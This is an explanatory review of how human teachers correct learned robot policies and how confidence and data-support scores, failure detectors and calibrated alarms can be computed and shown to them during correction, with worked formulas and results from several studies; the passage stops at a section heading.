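# Showing a learner's confidence and data support to a human teacher during policy correction

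## How do people correct a learned policy, and what can they not see?

Imitation learning programs a machine by example. A person demonstrates a task, usually many times, and an algorithm fits a rule, called a policy, that maps what the machine observes to what it does next. The system being trained is called the learner. This approach suits tasks that people can do but cannot easily write as code, such as folding a box or steering around parked cars. The first policy is often not good enough, so a person, called the teacher, watches it run and steps in when it goes wrong. Those interventions become new training data. The teacher normally sees only what the machine does, but software can often estimate the policy's confidence in its next action and how much training data it has for the current situation. Researchers have tried showing teachers these estimates, on a screen or through the robot's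 own movements, hoping to get better corrections.

### Copying, and how small errors grow

*An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (Osa, Pajarinen and colleagues, 2018) divides the field into methods that infer the demonstrator's hidden objective and methods that replicate the demonstrated behaviour directly. Direct replication is called behavioural cloning. It uses the demonstrations to fit a function from each input, such as a camera image, to the action the expert took. An early success was ALVINN, a 1980s project at Carnegie Mellon University in which a neural network steered a test vehicle on real roads. The network had a single hidden layer of five units and turned a 30-by-32 grid of image inputs into driving actions.

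A weakness of behavioural cloning is that the policy's mistakes change the inputs it receives next. Ordinary prediction does not have this problem, since a spam filter that misjudges one email still gets the same next email. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) shows the effect of such mistakes in the racing game Super Tux Kart, on a floating track where the kart can fall off at any point. A person drove laps, and a simple controller learned to predict the joystick position from the game image five times a second. The person's laps were nearly all alike and included few examples of recovering from trouble. Once the controller drifted a little, it faced images unlike those it had learned from and had no example to follow. Adding more laps by the same person did not reduce the number of falls.

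The gap in the data is even clearer in the second game, Super Mario Bros., where the expert was a planning program that always jumped well before an obstacle. The learned controller often ended up pressed against an obstacle, a position the expert had never been in, and stayed there.

Suppose a policy errs with probability ε at each step in the situations the expert visits, and the task lasts T steps. If errors did not affect later steps, the policy would make about Tε of them. But an error at any step can cause mistakes at all the remaining steps, so the worst case grows as T²ε. With an error rate of one in a thousand and a task of 100 steps, that means 10 expected mistakes instead of 0.1. Most tasks will produce fewer mistakes than the worst case, but on some problems cloning does degrade at this quadratic rate.

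### The correction loop

The remedy is to collect the expert's answers in the situations the learner actually gets into. Ross and colleagues called their procedure for this DAgger, short for dataset aggregation. Its simplest form works as follows.

1. The expert demonstrates the task, and the system trains a first policy on the recording.
2. The policy runs, and the system records the situations it reaches, including ones the expert would never have reached.
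3. The expert supplies the right action for each of those situations.
4. The system adds the new pairs to all the earlier data, trains the next policy on the whole set, and goes back to step 2.

On the floating track, with one lap of data per round, the kart almost never fell after five rounds and never fell after fifteen. The theoretical worst case also improves, growing as uTε, where ε is the error on situations the learned policies run into and u is the damage one wrong action does if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. Where an expert could recover within a few steps, u is small and the quadratic growth disappears.

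Step 3 is awkward for a human, though easy for a planning program. In DAgger, the person steers while the policy drives, or while control switches between the two at random, so turning the wheel may have no effect. Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018) argue in *HG-DAgger* that people need to feel the system respond in order to control it well, and that the recorded actions get worse without this feedback. In their human-gated version, the policy drives until the person judges that it has entered an unsafe region. The person then takes the wheel, keeps sole control until the car is safe again, and hands it back. Only the actions from these takeovers enter the training data. The alternative is a robot-gated method, in which the learner or a monitor attached to it triggers the call for help.

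Kelly and colleagues tried all three methods on a real car weaving between simulated obstacles. Each method started with the same 10,000 expert-labelled actions and collected roughly 2,000 more in each of five rounds. Over the first 5,000 test samples, the cloned policy left the road six times and had one collision, DAgger had one of each, and HG-DAgger had none. These counts are tiny, and the researchers treat them only as a sign that the method deserves more real-world testing. Because HG-DAgger relies on a person to decide when to take over, it does not suit settings where that person cannot recognise danger and react quickly.

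The procedure is still in use eight years later. *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) trained a shared policy across as many as 96 robots, using a multi-robot HG-DAgger to prepare the policy before the robots began learning from their own successes. Operators watched, took over when needed and handed control back. The system did not use the first moments of each takeover as training targets, because people hesitate or jerk the controls just after taking over.

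*Pixel-UMI* (Liu, Tao and colleagues, 2026) measures more directly what corrections can achieve. The team taught a two-armed mobile robot to fold a cardboard box and to put a jacket on a hanger. The initial policy learned from 393 human demonstrations of the box task and 261 of the jacket task, which people recorded with instrumented grippers and no robot present. It averaged 6.82% on a score that credits each completed stage of the task. An operator then corrected the policy's mistakes as it ran until the team had 60 successful corrected runs per task. After the team retrained the policy from scratch on all the data, the average score rose to 50.68%. A second round of the same size raised it to 79.77%.

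Some of that gain probably comes from simply having robot data. The human recordings captured motion but not the robot commands needed to press, fold and crimp, which the corrected runs supplied. The gain is still large enough to take seriously, even with only 20 trials per experiment. Liu and colleagues also explain that a second round helped because the better policy got further into the task, so the operator could correct failures that the first policy had never reached.

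In one comparison, training on the takeovers alone, as HG-DAgger does, gave 47.27% and then 69.77%. Keeping the complete runs, including the stretches where the operator did nothing, gave better results. With this method, the operator also teaches the policy by leaving it alone. If the operator lets a clumsy grasp pass because it happened to hold, and the run succeeds, the grasp goes into the training set as something to copy.

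### What the teacher cannot see

Most systems built on this loop leave the operator a lot to do. *UniIntervene++* (2026) describes the operator as having to monitor the robot, choose when to intervene and produce the corrective action. All three tasks depend on the operator's judgement of the policy, which is based on a handful of runs.

A teacher who watches a gripper pick up a hanger and hold on can't tell whether the policy has learned a grasp that works across lighting, angle and fabric, or whether the gripper closed at roughly the right moment by luck. The teacher can at least see a failure, but a lucky success gives them no reason to step in.

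It is just as hard for a teacher to see where the learner has too little data. Sena and Howard (2019), in *Quantifying Teaching Behaviour in Robot Learning from Demonstration*, describe teaching as a loop in which the teacher cannot observe the learner's ability directly and has to infer it from the attempts she watches. In their maze task, a robot arm must reach a target from anywhere in a starting zone, which they divide into 140 points. A teacher who sees the robot succeed from four of those points still doesn't know whether it can succeed from the other 136. She may overestimate the robot and stop while it still fails from some of them, or underestimate it and repeat demonstrations that add almost nothing.

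This makes it hard to know when to stop teaching. Human pupils help by frowning, nodding or looking lost, but people teaching a robot typically cannot see what it has already learned, as Huang, Huang and colleagues (2019) point out in *Nonverbal Robot Feedback for Human Teachers*. In their simulations, teachers without feedback from the learner substantially overestimated how well it was doing.

Some systems show the operator more than the robot's current behaviour. In *Correct Robots Before They Make Mistakes* (2026), the operator previews the policy's next motion and can take over before an error happens. This improves the timing of corrections, but the predicted path alone doesn't show how likely it is to be right or whether the policy was trained on similar scenes.

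The missing quantities are confidence, which is the learner's own estimate of how likely its chosen action is to be right, and data support, or data coverage, which is how densely the training data cover the learner's current situation. The two often rise and fall together, but not always. If half the demonstrators pass an obstacle on the left and half on the right, the policy may be unsure which way to go even though it has plenty of data. This is aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from noise or conflict in the examples, and more examples of the same kind will not remove it. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of data, so a new demonstration does help. Knowing which kind of uncertainty the learner has would help a teacher decide what to show next. High confidence with almost no data support is more dangerous, because the teacher cannot detect the problem from the confidence figure.

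Calibration is the agreement between a learner's stated confidence and its actual success rate. If a learner reports 80% confidence on a hundred occasions and succeeds on about eighty of them, it is well calibrated at that level. Calibration can only be judged over many attempts, so a teacher who watches one confident failure learns very little about whether to rely on the learner's stated confidence.

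Such numbers may carry information the teacher lacks. HG-DAgger measures the learner's "doubt" by the disagreement among several networks, and logs it whenever the driver takes over. Kelly and colleagues used the log to set a threshold for judging the finished policy. In simulation, the policy had about twelve times as many collisions per metre when it started from situations with doubt above the threshold as from those below it. The procedure doesn't show the driver this measure, and the result doesn't settle whether it should. In *No Free Checker*, a survey of ways to verify robot behaviour, Wan, Yue and colleagues (2026) caution that signals a model computes about itself describe the model, and are only indirect evidence of how well it does the task.

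### What "better oversight" can mean

A claim that a display improves oversight can refer to at least five outcomes, and experiments in this field do not all measure the same one.

The most consequential measure is the performance of the retrained policy, in falls per lap, collisions or stages completed. Sena and Howard define a teacher's efficacy as the share of the target task that the learner can do after teaching, and efficiency as that share divided by the number of demonstrations. In the maze, a robot that succeeds from 105 of the 140 points after five demonstrations gives an efficacy of 0.75 and an efficiency of 0.15. The distinction is useful because a display might halve the number of demonstrations needed without improving the final policy.

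Corrections help more when they come where the learner lacks something and when the teacher's action is better than the one it replaces, which is not guaranteed. *Q-OIL* (2026) recruited eight people familiar with robot teleoperation to supervise simulated robots, and scored each correction against a reference estimate of how good each action was for the task. The human action was better than the robot's in 51.8% to 69.9% of corrections. *ROVE* (2026) likewise treats human interventions on humanoid robots as mixed in quality. Teaching skill is part of the problem, and training can improve it. Zhu, Sun and Howard (2024), in *Using Machine Teaching to Boost Novices' Robot Teaching Skill*, found that training novices improved their teaching by 78.83% on average, as measured by how accurately the robot learned the skill. A display that tells a teacher where to intervene does not improve their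 skill at making the correction.

Participants in *Q-OIL* tended to take over once the robot's progress had stalled, when the trouble was already visible. Taking over earlier could prevent a crash, but a supervisor who intervenes at every small deviation spends more effort and never finds out whether the policy would have recovered.

Researchers can measure how accurately the teacher understands the learner by asking her to predict how well the robot will do and comparing her prediction with its actual performance. This accuracy matters for deciding when to stop teaching and whether to deploy the robot. Workload is the attention and effort that teaching takes. *Learning from Fleet Experience* explains that workload matters in practice because someone has to remain available to watch the robots and take over, and it is difficult to add people as the number of robots grows.

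A better estimate of the learner does not always make teaching more effective. In simulations by Huang and colleagues, the learner signalled what it expected the teacher to do next and how sure it was. This improved the simulated teachers' estimate of the learner in most of the conditions tested, but it made teaching more effective in only one, where the learner had started from mistaken assumptions that examples could correct. In the other conditions, the learner could not represent the task properly, so no choice of examples would have taught it, although the teacher benefited from knowing this.

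A display could also improve one outcome and worsen another. A confidence meter beside the video feed might help a supervisor understand the learner more accurately but still make her react late, if she is reading the meter when the gripper slips. A steady high reading might reduce her workload because she feels able to look away. That is useful if the reading is well calibrated, but otherwise it leads to over-trust, which means relying on the system when its performance does not warrant it.

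## How are confidence and data support computed?

Software estimates data support by comparing the learner's current situation with the situations in its training set. It estimates confidence by examining the policy's output, for instance by running the policy several times on the same camera image and checking whether the actions agree. Most of these methods return a score that rises as the learner becomes less sure or moves further from its data. The units differ between methods, so a 0.6 from one can't be compared directly with a 0.6 from another.

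Much of the recent work concerns vision-language-action models (VLAs), which are large policies that take camera images and a written instruction and output robot actions, usually in chunks of several.

### Distance to the nearest training examples

A computer stores a situation as a list of numbers. The list can hold measured positions, or it can be an embedding, which is a neural network's internal summary of what it receives. A situation whose list lies far from every training example has little data support. One score combines the distances to the three nearest examples:

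U = 0.55·d1 + 0.30·d2 + 0.15·d3

Here d1, d2 and d3 are the distances to the nearest, second-nearest and third-nearest training examples. The weights add up to 1, so U is an average distance that gives the nearest example the most weight. For distances of 2, 4 and 6, U = 1.1 + 1.2 + 0.9 = 3.2. Whether 3.2 is large depends on how far apart the training examples usually are. Teachers in a Tetris study, described later, saw this score on their screens.

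Computing support from the three nearest examples is safer than using only the nearest one. If a single stray example is exactly where the learner is and the next two are 8 units away, the nearest distance is 0, which looks like perfect support, but U, which uses all three distances, is 3.6. Using three examples protects less against stray data with video, because all three may be consecutive frames of one demonstration.

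The formula also leaves out the teacher's actions, so U is the same whether the actions in the three nearest examples agree or contradict one another. The result also depends on which numbers are compared. In a pixel-by-pixel comparison, dimming a lamp can produce a bigger difference than moving a cup two centimetres, though the cup's position matters more for gripping it.

*Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models* (Lee and Har, 2026) tested two related scores on a VLA. PCA-KMeans compresses the embeddings from successful runs, clusters them, and measures the distance from the current embedding to the nearest cluster centre. Random network distillation, or RND, trains one network to copy the output of another whose weights are random and fixed. The copy learns only from familiar embeddings, so its error tends to be larger on unfamiliar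 ones.

### Gaussian-process variance

A Gaussian process is a statistical model that expects similar inputs to have similar outputs and attaches a variance to each prediction. It measures similarity with a kernel, commonly k(z, z′) = exp(−‖z − z′‖² / 2ℓ²), which equals 1 for identical inputs and falls towards 0 as they move apart. The bandwidth ℓ sets how quickly it falls. Given training inputs Z, the variance at a new input z is

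u(z) = k(z, z) − k(z, Z)(K + λI)⁻¹k(Z, z)

K holds the similarities among the training inputs, I is the identity matrix, and λ is a small constant that allows for noise. The first term is the uncertainty before any data, which is 1 with this kernel, and the second is how much the data reduce it. With one training example and λ = 0.001, the variance is 0.001 at the example, 0.63 one bandwidth away, and 0.98 two bandwidths away. An advantage over U is that the matrix inverse accounts for repeated data, so ten copies of the same video frame lower the variance barely more than one copy does.

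In his thesis, *Uncertainty-aware Interactive Imitation Learning for Robot Manipulation*, Franzese (2024) used Gaussian processes as the policy and used their variance to keep the arm close to regions the demonstrations covered. In *Post-hoc Epistemic Uncertainty for Vision–Language–Action Policies*, Keller, Bloße and colleagues (2026) added the same variance to SmolVLA, an already trained VLA, without retraining it. They passed its training observations through the policy once, collected the embeddings and factorised one matrix.

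This formula does not include the action either. It measures coverage, and a policy can still act badly in a situation its data cover well. The result also depends on the embedding, as Keller and colleagues showed by disturbing one input at a time. They report AUROC, the chance that a score ranks a randomly chosen disturbed scene above a normal one, where 0.5 equals a coin flip and 1 is perfect. When the robot's reported gripper position was wrong by 3 cm, the variance had an AUROC of 0.50 on a combined embedding of images, instruction and robot state, and 1.00 on the robot state alone. The opposite happened when the instruction named objects missing from the scene. Each input was familiar separately, so the separate scores stayed at 0.50, while the combined score reached 0.93.

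### Probabilities from a classifier

If a policy chooses from a fixed menu of actions, its last layer usually gives each action i a raw score s_i and turns the scores into probabilities:

p_i = exp(s_i) / Σ_j exp(s_j)

The confidence is the largest action probability. Entropy, −Σ p_i log p_i, uses all the action probabilities and is highest when they are equal.

These probabilities can rise as inputs move away from the training data. With two actions, the confidence depends only on the gap s between their raw scores: p = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˢ). A gap of 1 gives 73% and a gap of 5 gives 99.3%. In a simple linear classifier, the gap keeps growing as the input moves away from the boundary between the two actions, even where there is no training data, so an input unlike any in the training data can get the highest confidence.

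Probabilities of this kind were also poor indicators of success for SmolVLA. Keller and colleagues compared several scores with the policy's success rate on ten tasks from LIBERO, a simulated benchmark of household manipulation. Uncertainty should be high where success is low, but entropy and perplexity, both computed from the word-like tokens in the language part of the model, had rank correlations with success of only −0.09 and −0.14, or effectively none. Many newer VLAs produce continuous motion and have no action probabilities to read.

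### Spread among sampled actions

Generative policies offer a substitute. A diffusion policy, for example, starts from random noise and refines it step by step into a chunk of actions. Different starting noise can lead to a different chunk, so software can draw several chunks and measure how much they vary, most simply by taking their standard deviation.

A current example comes from Wong, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *WISER-RL*, who used a kernel disagreement score to decide when a GPT model should take over from a small diffusion policy. For N sampled chunks X₁ to X_N, the score is

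D = 1 − [1 / N(N−1)] · Σ_{i≠j} exp(−‖X_i − X_j‖² / 2h²)

Each exponential is the similarity of two chunks, so D is one minus the average similarity over all pairs. D is 0 when the chunks are identical and approaches 1 when they are all far apart. Wong and colleagues drew eight chunks, each with 16 actions of seven numbers, and set the bandwidth h to 2.

Eight samples give a noisy estimate. With N samples, its variance is provably at most 1/(2N), so with eight its standard deviation could be as high as 0.25. The team therefore smoothed the score over time, keeping 75% of the old value and adding 25% of the new one. This delays the score's response to changes. If the raw score jumped from 0 to 1 and stayed there, the smoothed score would not pass their lowest threshold, 0.6, until the fourth reading.

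The score is zero whenever the policy gives the same answer every time, no matter how far the situation is from the training data. It also adds jitter around a single plan to the distance between two different plans, though a teacher would want to keep them separate.

In practice, sampled actions often spread out in unfamiliar situations, but their spread is not a dependable guide to coverage. Keller and colleagues tested a similar measure, the entropy of sampled action chunks, on a policy trained on only three of the ten tasks. Tasks with fewer demonstrations tended to have higher entropy, with a rank correlation of 0.64. After ten rounds of added demonstrations, when every task had some, the correlation was 0.21.

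### Disagreement within an ensemble

An ensemble is a set of networks trained for the same task from different random starting weights, often on different resamplings of the data. If network m proposes action a_m and the average proposal is ā, the disagreement among M networks is

V = (1/M) · Σ_m (a_m − ā)²

Where data are dense, training leads the networks to similar answers. Where there are no data, nothing constrains the networks to agree, and their answers tend to differ. With invented numbers, proposals of 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1 give a V of about 0.007, while −0.8, 0.3 and 1.4 give about 0.81. The driver's "doubt" log in HG-DAgger came from this kind of measure.

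The variance gives a false alarm when two actions are equally good. Datta, Hoque and colleagues, in *IIFL*, a 2023 method for supervising fleets of robots, use the example of a robot that can pass above or below an obstacle. One network may choose the upper route and another the lower, so the variance is large although both routes are well known. Their remedy compares whole distributions of actions. For two networks with action distributions P and Q, they compute the Jeffreys divergence:

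D_J(P, Q) = D_KL(P‖Q) + D_KL(Q‖P)

Each term on the right measures how poorly one distribution describes actions drawn from the other. If both networks give each route a probability of one half, the divergence is zero and there is no alarm. In a simulated cube-stacking task with 100 robots and scripted supervisors who used four different grasps, sending supervisors to the robots with high divergence produced 26.7 successful stacks on average, compared with none when supervisors were sent at random.

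Ensembles can also err in the other direction by agreeing on a wrong action, because separately trained networks often learn nearly the same function. Processor time is another obstacle. Each time Keller and colleagues updated their policy, a two-network ensemble score took 43.8 extra minutes of it, mostly to retrain the second network. The less demanding of their two Gaussian-process scores took one minute.

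Lee and Har avoid the extra training with perturbation-based failure detection (PFD), which makes four copies of a single network and adds small random changes to selected weights in each. They run the original and the copies with the same starting noise and measure the variance of the resulting actions. How well this works depends on the strength of the changes. In their real-robot tuning runs, a strength of 0.10 gave an AUROC of 0.750 for telling failures from successes, while 0.30 gave 0.400, which is worse than guessing. The best strength for the same model in simulation was 0.6, so a strength that works well in one environment can work poorly in another.

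### Missing examples and conflicting examples

Suppose two networks each choose between −1 (left) and 1 (right). In one situation, both networks pick left half the time and right half the time. In another, the first network always picks left and the second always picks right. The overall variance of the action is 1 in both cases, but the causes differ. A standard formula separates them, where θ stands for the weights of a network that fits the training data:

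total variance = average over θ of [variance of the action given θ] + variance over θ of [average action given θ]

The first term is aleatoric uncertainty and the second is epistemic. When both networks split evenly between left and right, the aleatoric part is 1 and the epistemic part is 0. When each network is certain but they disagree, the aleatoric part is 0 and the epistemic part is 1. An ensemble is meant to measure epistemic uncertainty, while sampling from one fixed policy measures aleatoric uncertainty.

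Human teachers produce a lot of aleatoric uncertainty because they change their minds, make mistakes and find better ways of doing a task halfway through. The learner in *Uncertainties based queries for Interactive policy learning with evaluations and corrections* (Celemin and Kober, 2021) estimates this separately from epistemic uncertainty. Its epistemic estimate is the disagreement within an ensemble. For the aleatoric estimate, it compares the policy's choices with the recorded demonstrations and trains another model to predict the policy's error rate, meaning how often its choices differ from the demonstrations. If 60 demonstrations in one situation go right and 40 go left, a policy that always goes right will differ from 40% of them, and more training on the same demonstrations won't change that. A high predicted error rate in a well-covered situation therefore suggests that the demonstrations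 conflict.

It could also mean that the policy has not learned the situation well, and the error rate alone is not enough to distinguish these possibilities. Still, in experiments on simulated control problems and a real robot arm, the method did better than learners that used only corrections or only evaluative feedback, especially when the teacher's input was noisy or wrong. Celemin and Kober (2023), in *Knowledge- and ambiguity-aware robot learning from corrective and evaluative feedback*, tested a fuller version with users, and it learned faster from highly ambiguous teachers than other methods did. Both versions use the estimates to prompt requests for help, which a later section covers.

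When demonstrations conflict, the teacher must choose one or indicate that both are acceptable. Some ambiguous cases fall between missing and conflicting examples. Franzese describes a robot that has seen someone reach towards a spot where several objects could be the goal. Repeating the same scene does not help, but a nudge in the right direction does, and so would an example with the objects rearranged.

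### When confidence and support come apart

In this invented example, a learner approaches an obstacle and its action is a steering value from −1 (left) to 1 (right). The training data cover the situation well, with some demonstrations on each side. Five sampled actions are −1, −1, 1, 1 and 1. Their mean is 0.2 and their standard deviation is about 0.98, close to the largest possible on this scale. The kernel disagreement score D is also raised. With a bandwidth of 1, four of the ten pairs match exactly and have similarity 1, and the other six have similarity 0.14, so D is about 0.52. A teacher who saw only these figures would think the learner did not know what to do, although every sampled action is a valid way around the obstacle.

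Even when the learner is far from all its data, five samples could all be 0.2. The standard deviation and D would then both be 0, and the learner would look completely sure of an action that no example supports. The mean is 0.2 in both situations, so a display that showed only the average planned action would look the same in each.

Confidence and data support can combine in four ways. The advice in the table follows from what each quantity measures, not from an experiment. The distances are values of U, on a scale where neighbouring training examples are about 0.5 apart.

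| | High data support | Low data support |
|---|---|---|
| High confidence | Invented case: U = 0.4, samples 1, 1, 1, 1, 1. Let the learner run and check it occasionally. If it still fails, look for a mistake that the demonstrations share, or for a policy that has not fitted them. | Invented case: U = 9, samples 0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2. Disregard the confidence. Watch closely, be ready to take over, and add demonstrations here even if the first attempt succeeds. |
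| Low confidence | Invented case: U = 0.4, samples −1, −1, 1, 1, 1. Check whether the options are all valid. If they are, leave the learner alone. If not, correct it the same way each time. | Invented case: U = 9, samples −0.9, −0.4, 0.2, 0.7, 1. Take over early and demonstrate the task from here. |

The strongest reason to compute both confidence and data support is that a learner can have high confidence where it has little data support. FIPER, a 2025 failure detector described in Wan and colleagues' survey, combines the two by checking whether the policy's observations look unfamiliar and measuring the uncertainty in its action chunks.

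### Turning a score into an alarm

None of these scores has a natural cut-off. Conformal prediction uses data to choose one with a guarantee. The version Lee and Har used works as follows.

1. Collect N successful runs and keep them separate from the data that fitted the score.
2. Record the highest score in each run.
3. Choose a tolerable false-alarm rate α and compute k = (N + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.
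4. Sort the N recorded values and use the k-th smallest as the threshold.

With 50 simulated runs and α = 0.05, k was 49, so the threshold was the second-highest value. The real robot had only 20 runs, so k was 20 and the threshold was the highest value. With fewer than 19 runs, there is no usable threshold for α = 0.05.

Calibration guarantees that a new successful run will set off the alarm with probability at most α, provided the runs are exchangeable. Roughly, this means that the new run comes from the same conditions as the calibration runs and could have been any one of them. A supervisor most needs the alarm when the cup, camera angle or task is different, but those changes can break this assumption.

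The guarantee also doesn't limit how many failures are missed. It holds for any score, even a random one. A random score with a 5% threshold would flag about 5% of the successful runs, as guaranteed, but only about 5% of the failures.

*Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues, 2026) aims to control both false alarms and missed failures. Its detector, VLA-TuG, is trained on labelled runs to predict failure from a VLA's embeddings. Calibration searches for thresholds at which, with high probability, the false-alarm rate is at most α and the share of failures caught before they happen is at least β. This requires both successful and failed runs, with the moment of failure marked in each failed run. On familiar tasks, both targets held every time the procedure certified a threshold, compared with 57–71%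 of the time for the baselines. On tasks outside the calibration set, the false-alarm target held less reliably, in 40–86% of certified cases depending on the setting, compared with 0–21% for the baselines.

### How well do the scores predict failure?

Lee and Har ran the widest comparison of scores that need no examples of failure. They tested the VLA π0.5 on 12 altered versions of LIBERO task sets, with moved objects, different surroundings or different colours and textures, and recorded 500 runs for each version. They also trained it on a real arm to put a green cup in a box, then tested it with a black cup, which gave 30 successes and 20 failures. AUROC here is the chance that a failed run scores higher than a successful one.

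| Measure | What it computes | AUROC, average of 12 simulated shifts | AUROC, real robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| PCA-KMeans | Distance to the nearest cluster of familiar embeddings | 0.625 | 0.822 |
| RND | Copying error on the current embedding | 0.736 | 0.948 |
| Action entropy | Entropy of sampled gripper positions | 0.843 | 0.716 |
| Sampling | Variance of sampled actions | 0.814 | 0.803 |
| PFD | Variance across disturbed copies of the network | 0.866 | 0.862 |

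PFD is the most consistent of the five methods. RND clearly beats it on the real robot, where there was one task and one kind of change, so an unfamiliar embedding probably meant only an unfamiliar cup. In the simulated tests, successful runs could also look unfamiliar, and PCA-KMeans fell well below 0.5 on some task sets. Every method scored poorly on some task sets, which the averages don't show. On one set with moved objects, for example, sampling scored 0.484 and PFD 0.640.

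Balanced accuracy is the mean of the share of failures a method flags and the share of successes it does not flag. With its conformal threshold applied, PFD averaged 0.760 on this measure, compared with 0.712 for sampling. A supervisor relying on either method would see many errors.

Wong and colleagues report values of 0.79 to 0.97 for their kernel score on four LIBERO task sets. They replayed runs from ten successive rounds of training, during which the policy became more successful and less variable, so some of that accuracy may come from distinguishing early policies from late ones. Both studies also call for caution because they take the highest score in each run. Failed runs usually continue until time runs out, which gives the score more chances to reach a high value.

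Keller and colleagues reported much lower figures for a harder problem, predicting which attempts at a single task would fail from various ordinary starting positions. They scored only the first observation, before the robot moved. Their two Gaussian-process scores had AUROCs of 0.57 and 0.61, and two ensemble scores had 0.54 and 0.55. The same scores had looked good in comparisons between tasks, where both Gaussian-process scores and the better ensemble score had rank correlations of about 0.75 with task success. But a plain count of each task's demonstrations reached 0.82, which suggests that the scores were mostly detecting which tasks the training data included. Chance also limited how well failures could be predicted, because about 44% of the variation in outcomes came from repeated attempts at the same starting position.

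When the team deliberately disturbed the scene, prediction within a task improved to between 0.75 and 0.79. The policy succeeded in 79% of undisturbed runs, 13% of runs with a heavily reworded instruction, and none with the wrist camera blacked out. But the changes that were easiest to detect were not always the most harmful. Some changes that the scores detected almost perfectly reduced success by less than 20 percentage points, while some rearrangements of objects that they detected only moderately well reduced it by about 40. On this evidence, data-support scores are a reasonable guide to which tasks and conditions need more demonstrations, but they are poor at predicting whether the next attempt at a familiar task will work.

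Some failures have little effect on a policy's uncertainty. A policy can stall while repeating the same confident motion, or carry out a familiar motion in the wrong place. In one run that Lee and Har show, the robot picked up a bowl correctly but set it down where the plate had been during training. PFD did flag that run, but Wan and colleagues warn that a failure can appear reliable on a policy's own signals if it looks familiar. To detect stalling, a detector called Sentinel uses a separate vision-language model to check whether the task is progressing.

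A supervisor also needs the warning early enough to act on it. On average, PFD raised its alarm 56% of the way through the failed runs it caught, but that figure does not show whether the robot had already made its mistake, such as dropping a bowl. Podolinsky and colleagues had people mark when the robot in each failed run made an obvious mistake or stalled badly enough to need help. They trained their detector only on what came before that moment, reasoning that later footage teaches it to recognise failures that have already happened. On unfamiliar tasks, the detector scored up to 30% better than the strongest learned alternative on a measure combining early detection and false alarms.

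## What can the display show, and through which channel?

A warning has to come early only if the teacher must act while the robot is moving. She can also correct a run after it has ended, using a record of it. Brenna Argall and her colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University built an early interface of this kind for wheeled robots, called Focused Feedback for Mobile Robot Policies (F3MRP). It draws the robot's path on a screen, shows how much data support the policy had along the path, and lets the teacher select a stretch to correct. The work grew out of Argall's 2009 thesis, *Learning Mobile Robot Motion Control from Demonstration and Corrective Feedback*. *Policy Feedback for the Refinement of Learned Motion Control* (Argall, Browning and Veloso, 2012) gives the fullest journal account.

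### Correcting a recorded path

F3MRP suits policies that act many times a second. At 30 decisions a second, a ten-second run contains 300 actions, each made up of numbers such as a forward speed and a turning rate. A teacher can see that the robot took a bend too slowly, but she can't say what each of those numbers should have been. The interface lets her correct many actions at once.

1. The learner completes a run. The system records the robot's position and heading at each moment, along with what the policy observed and which action it chose.
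2. The screen shows the recorded positions as a path.
3. The teacher selects part of the path, and the system retrieves the observations and actions from those moments.
4. She marks the stretch as good or chooses a correction, such as "increase speed".
5. The system adds the selected moments to the training data. It leaves the actions unchanged if she approved them and otherwise replaces them with corrected ones.

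Argall and colleagues call the corrections advice-operators. Each is a small function that turns an instruction into new numbers, so the teacher doesn't have to type them. If she selects 40 moments when the robot was moving at 0.5 metres per second and applies an operator that raises speed by 10%, the training set gains 40 examples at 0.55 metres per second. Argall, Browning and Veloso (2008), in *Learning Robot Motion Control with Demonstration and Advice-Operators*, first tried this on a Segway, a self-balancing two-wheeled robot, which had to drive to a target position. The corrections made the robot more successful and more accurate, and worked at least as well as more demonstrations.

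Argall, Browning and Veloso started with evaluative feedback. In *Learning by Demonstration with Critique from a Human Teacher* (2007), the teacher criticised a simulated robot's attempts to intercept a ball. They argued that people are better at judging a performance than an algorithm. *Learning robot motion control from demonstration and human advice* (2009), by the same researchers, reports that a learner whose only feedback was criticism came to exceed its teacher in success and efficiency. But unlike an advice-operator, criticism doesn't supply a better action.

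When teachers correct a recording, they also don't have to bring the robot back to the place where it went wrong. Argall's thesis presents this as a key advantage, because returning a moving robot to an exact state is difficult and often impossible. But the corrected action is untested. A driver who takes the wheel in HG-DAgger feels the car respond and can adjust, while a teacher who tells F3MRP to speed up through a bend finds out only on a later run whether the robot can still make the turn.

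### How far is too far?

One set of F3MRP experiments used locally weighted averaging policies. These choose an action by averaging the actions of the training examples nearest the current observation, with more weight on the closer ones. New examples affect the next prediction without retraining. Data support is easy to interpret because the neighbours directly produce the action. If they are far away, the policy is averaging examples from other situations. A deep network has no direct link between its nearest examples and its output.

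The interface still has to decide which distances count as large. F3MRP does this by fitting a Poisson distribution to distance data. Argall and colleagues chose this distribution because distances are never below zero and often cluster near it. They sorted the distances into 50 bins of equal width and used the counts to estimate the distribution's one parameter, λ. The probability of a distance falling in bin k is then

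P(k) = λᵏe^(−λ) / k!

Such a fit can grade how well the data support a point. Suppose, for example, that the bins are 0.1 wide, numbered from 0, and λ is 2. A distance of 0.25 falls in bin 2, and the fitted distribution puts 59% of distances in that bin or higher, so 0.25 is ordinary. A distance of 0.65 falls in bin 6, and the distribution puts only 1.7% of distances in that bin or higher. A display could mark the first point as well supported and the second as poorly supported.

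This scale adapts to the data, so the designer doesn't have to guess a cut-off for each robot, but the probabilities depend on the number of bins. With 100 bins instead of 50 over the same range, λ would roughly double and the probability for 0.65 would fall from 1.7% to under 0.1% for the same robot and data. The Poisson distribution also has a variance equal to its mean. If real distances are more spread out than that, the fit would make ordinary distances look rare.

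### Did showing data support help?

Feedback through F3MRP improved the policies. In the 2012 comparison, it was more effective than further demonstrations and needed smaller datasets. Corrections also covered observations and actions that further demonstrations did not.

These results are evidence for correcting recorded runs, not for displaying data support. According to the notes in *Policy Feedback for the Refinement of Learned Motion Control*, one experiment used an earlier version of F3MRP with no visual display of support, so the display can't have caused the improvement there. Also according to the notes, one of the authors gave both the demonstrations and the feedback. Someone who helped design the operators knows what each will do to the data, and may already have a good idea of where the data are thin. A stronger test would give the same recorded runs to many teachers outside the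 project, hide the support markings from half of them, and compare the retrained policies.

### During the run or afterwards

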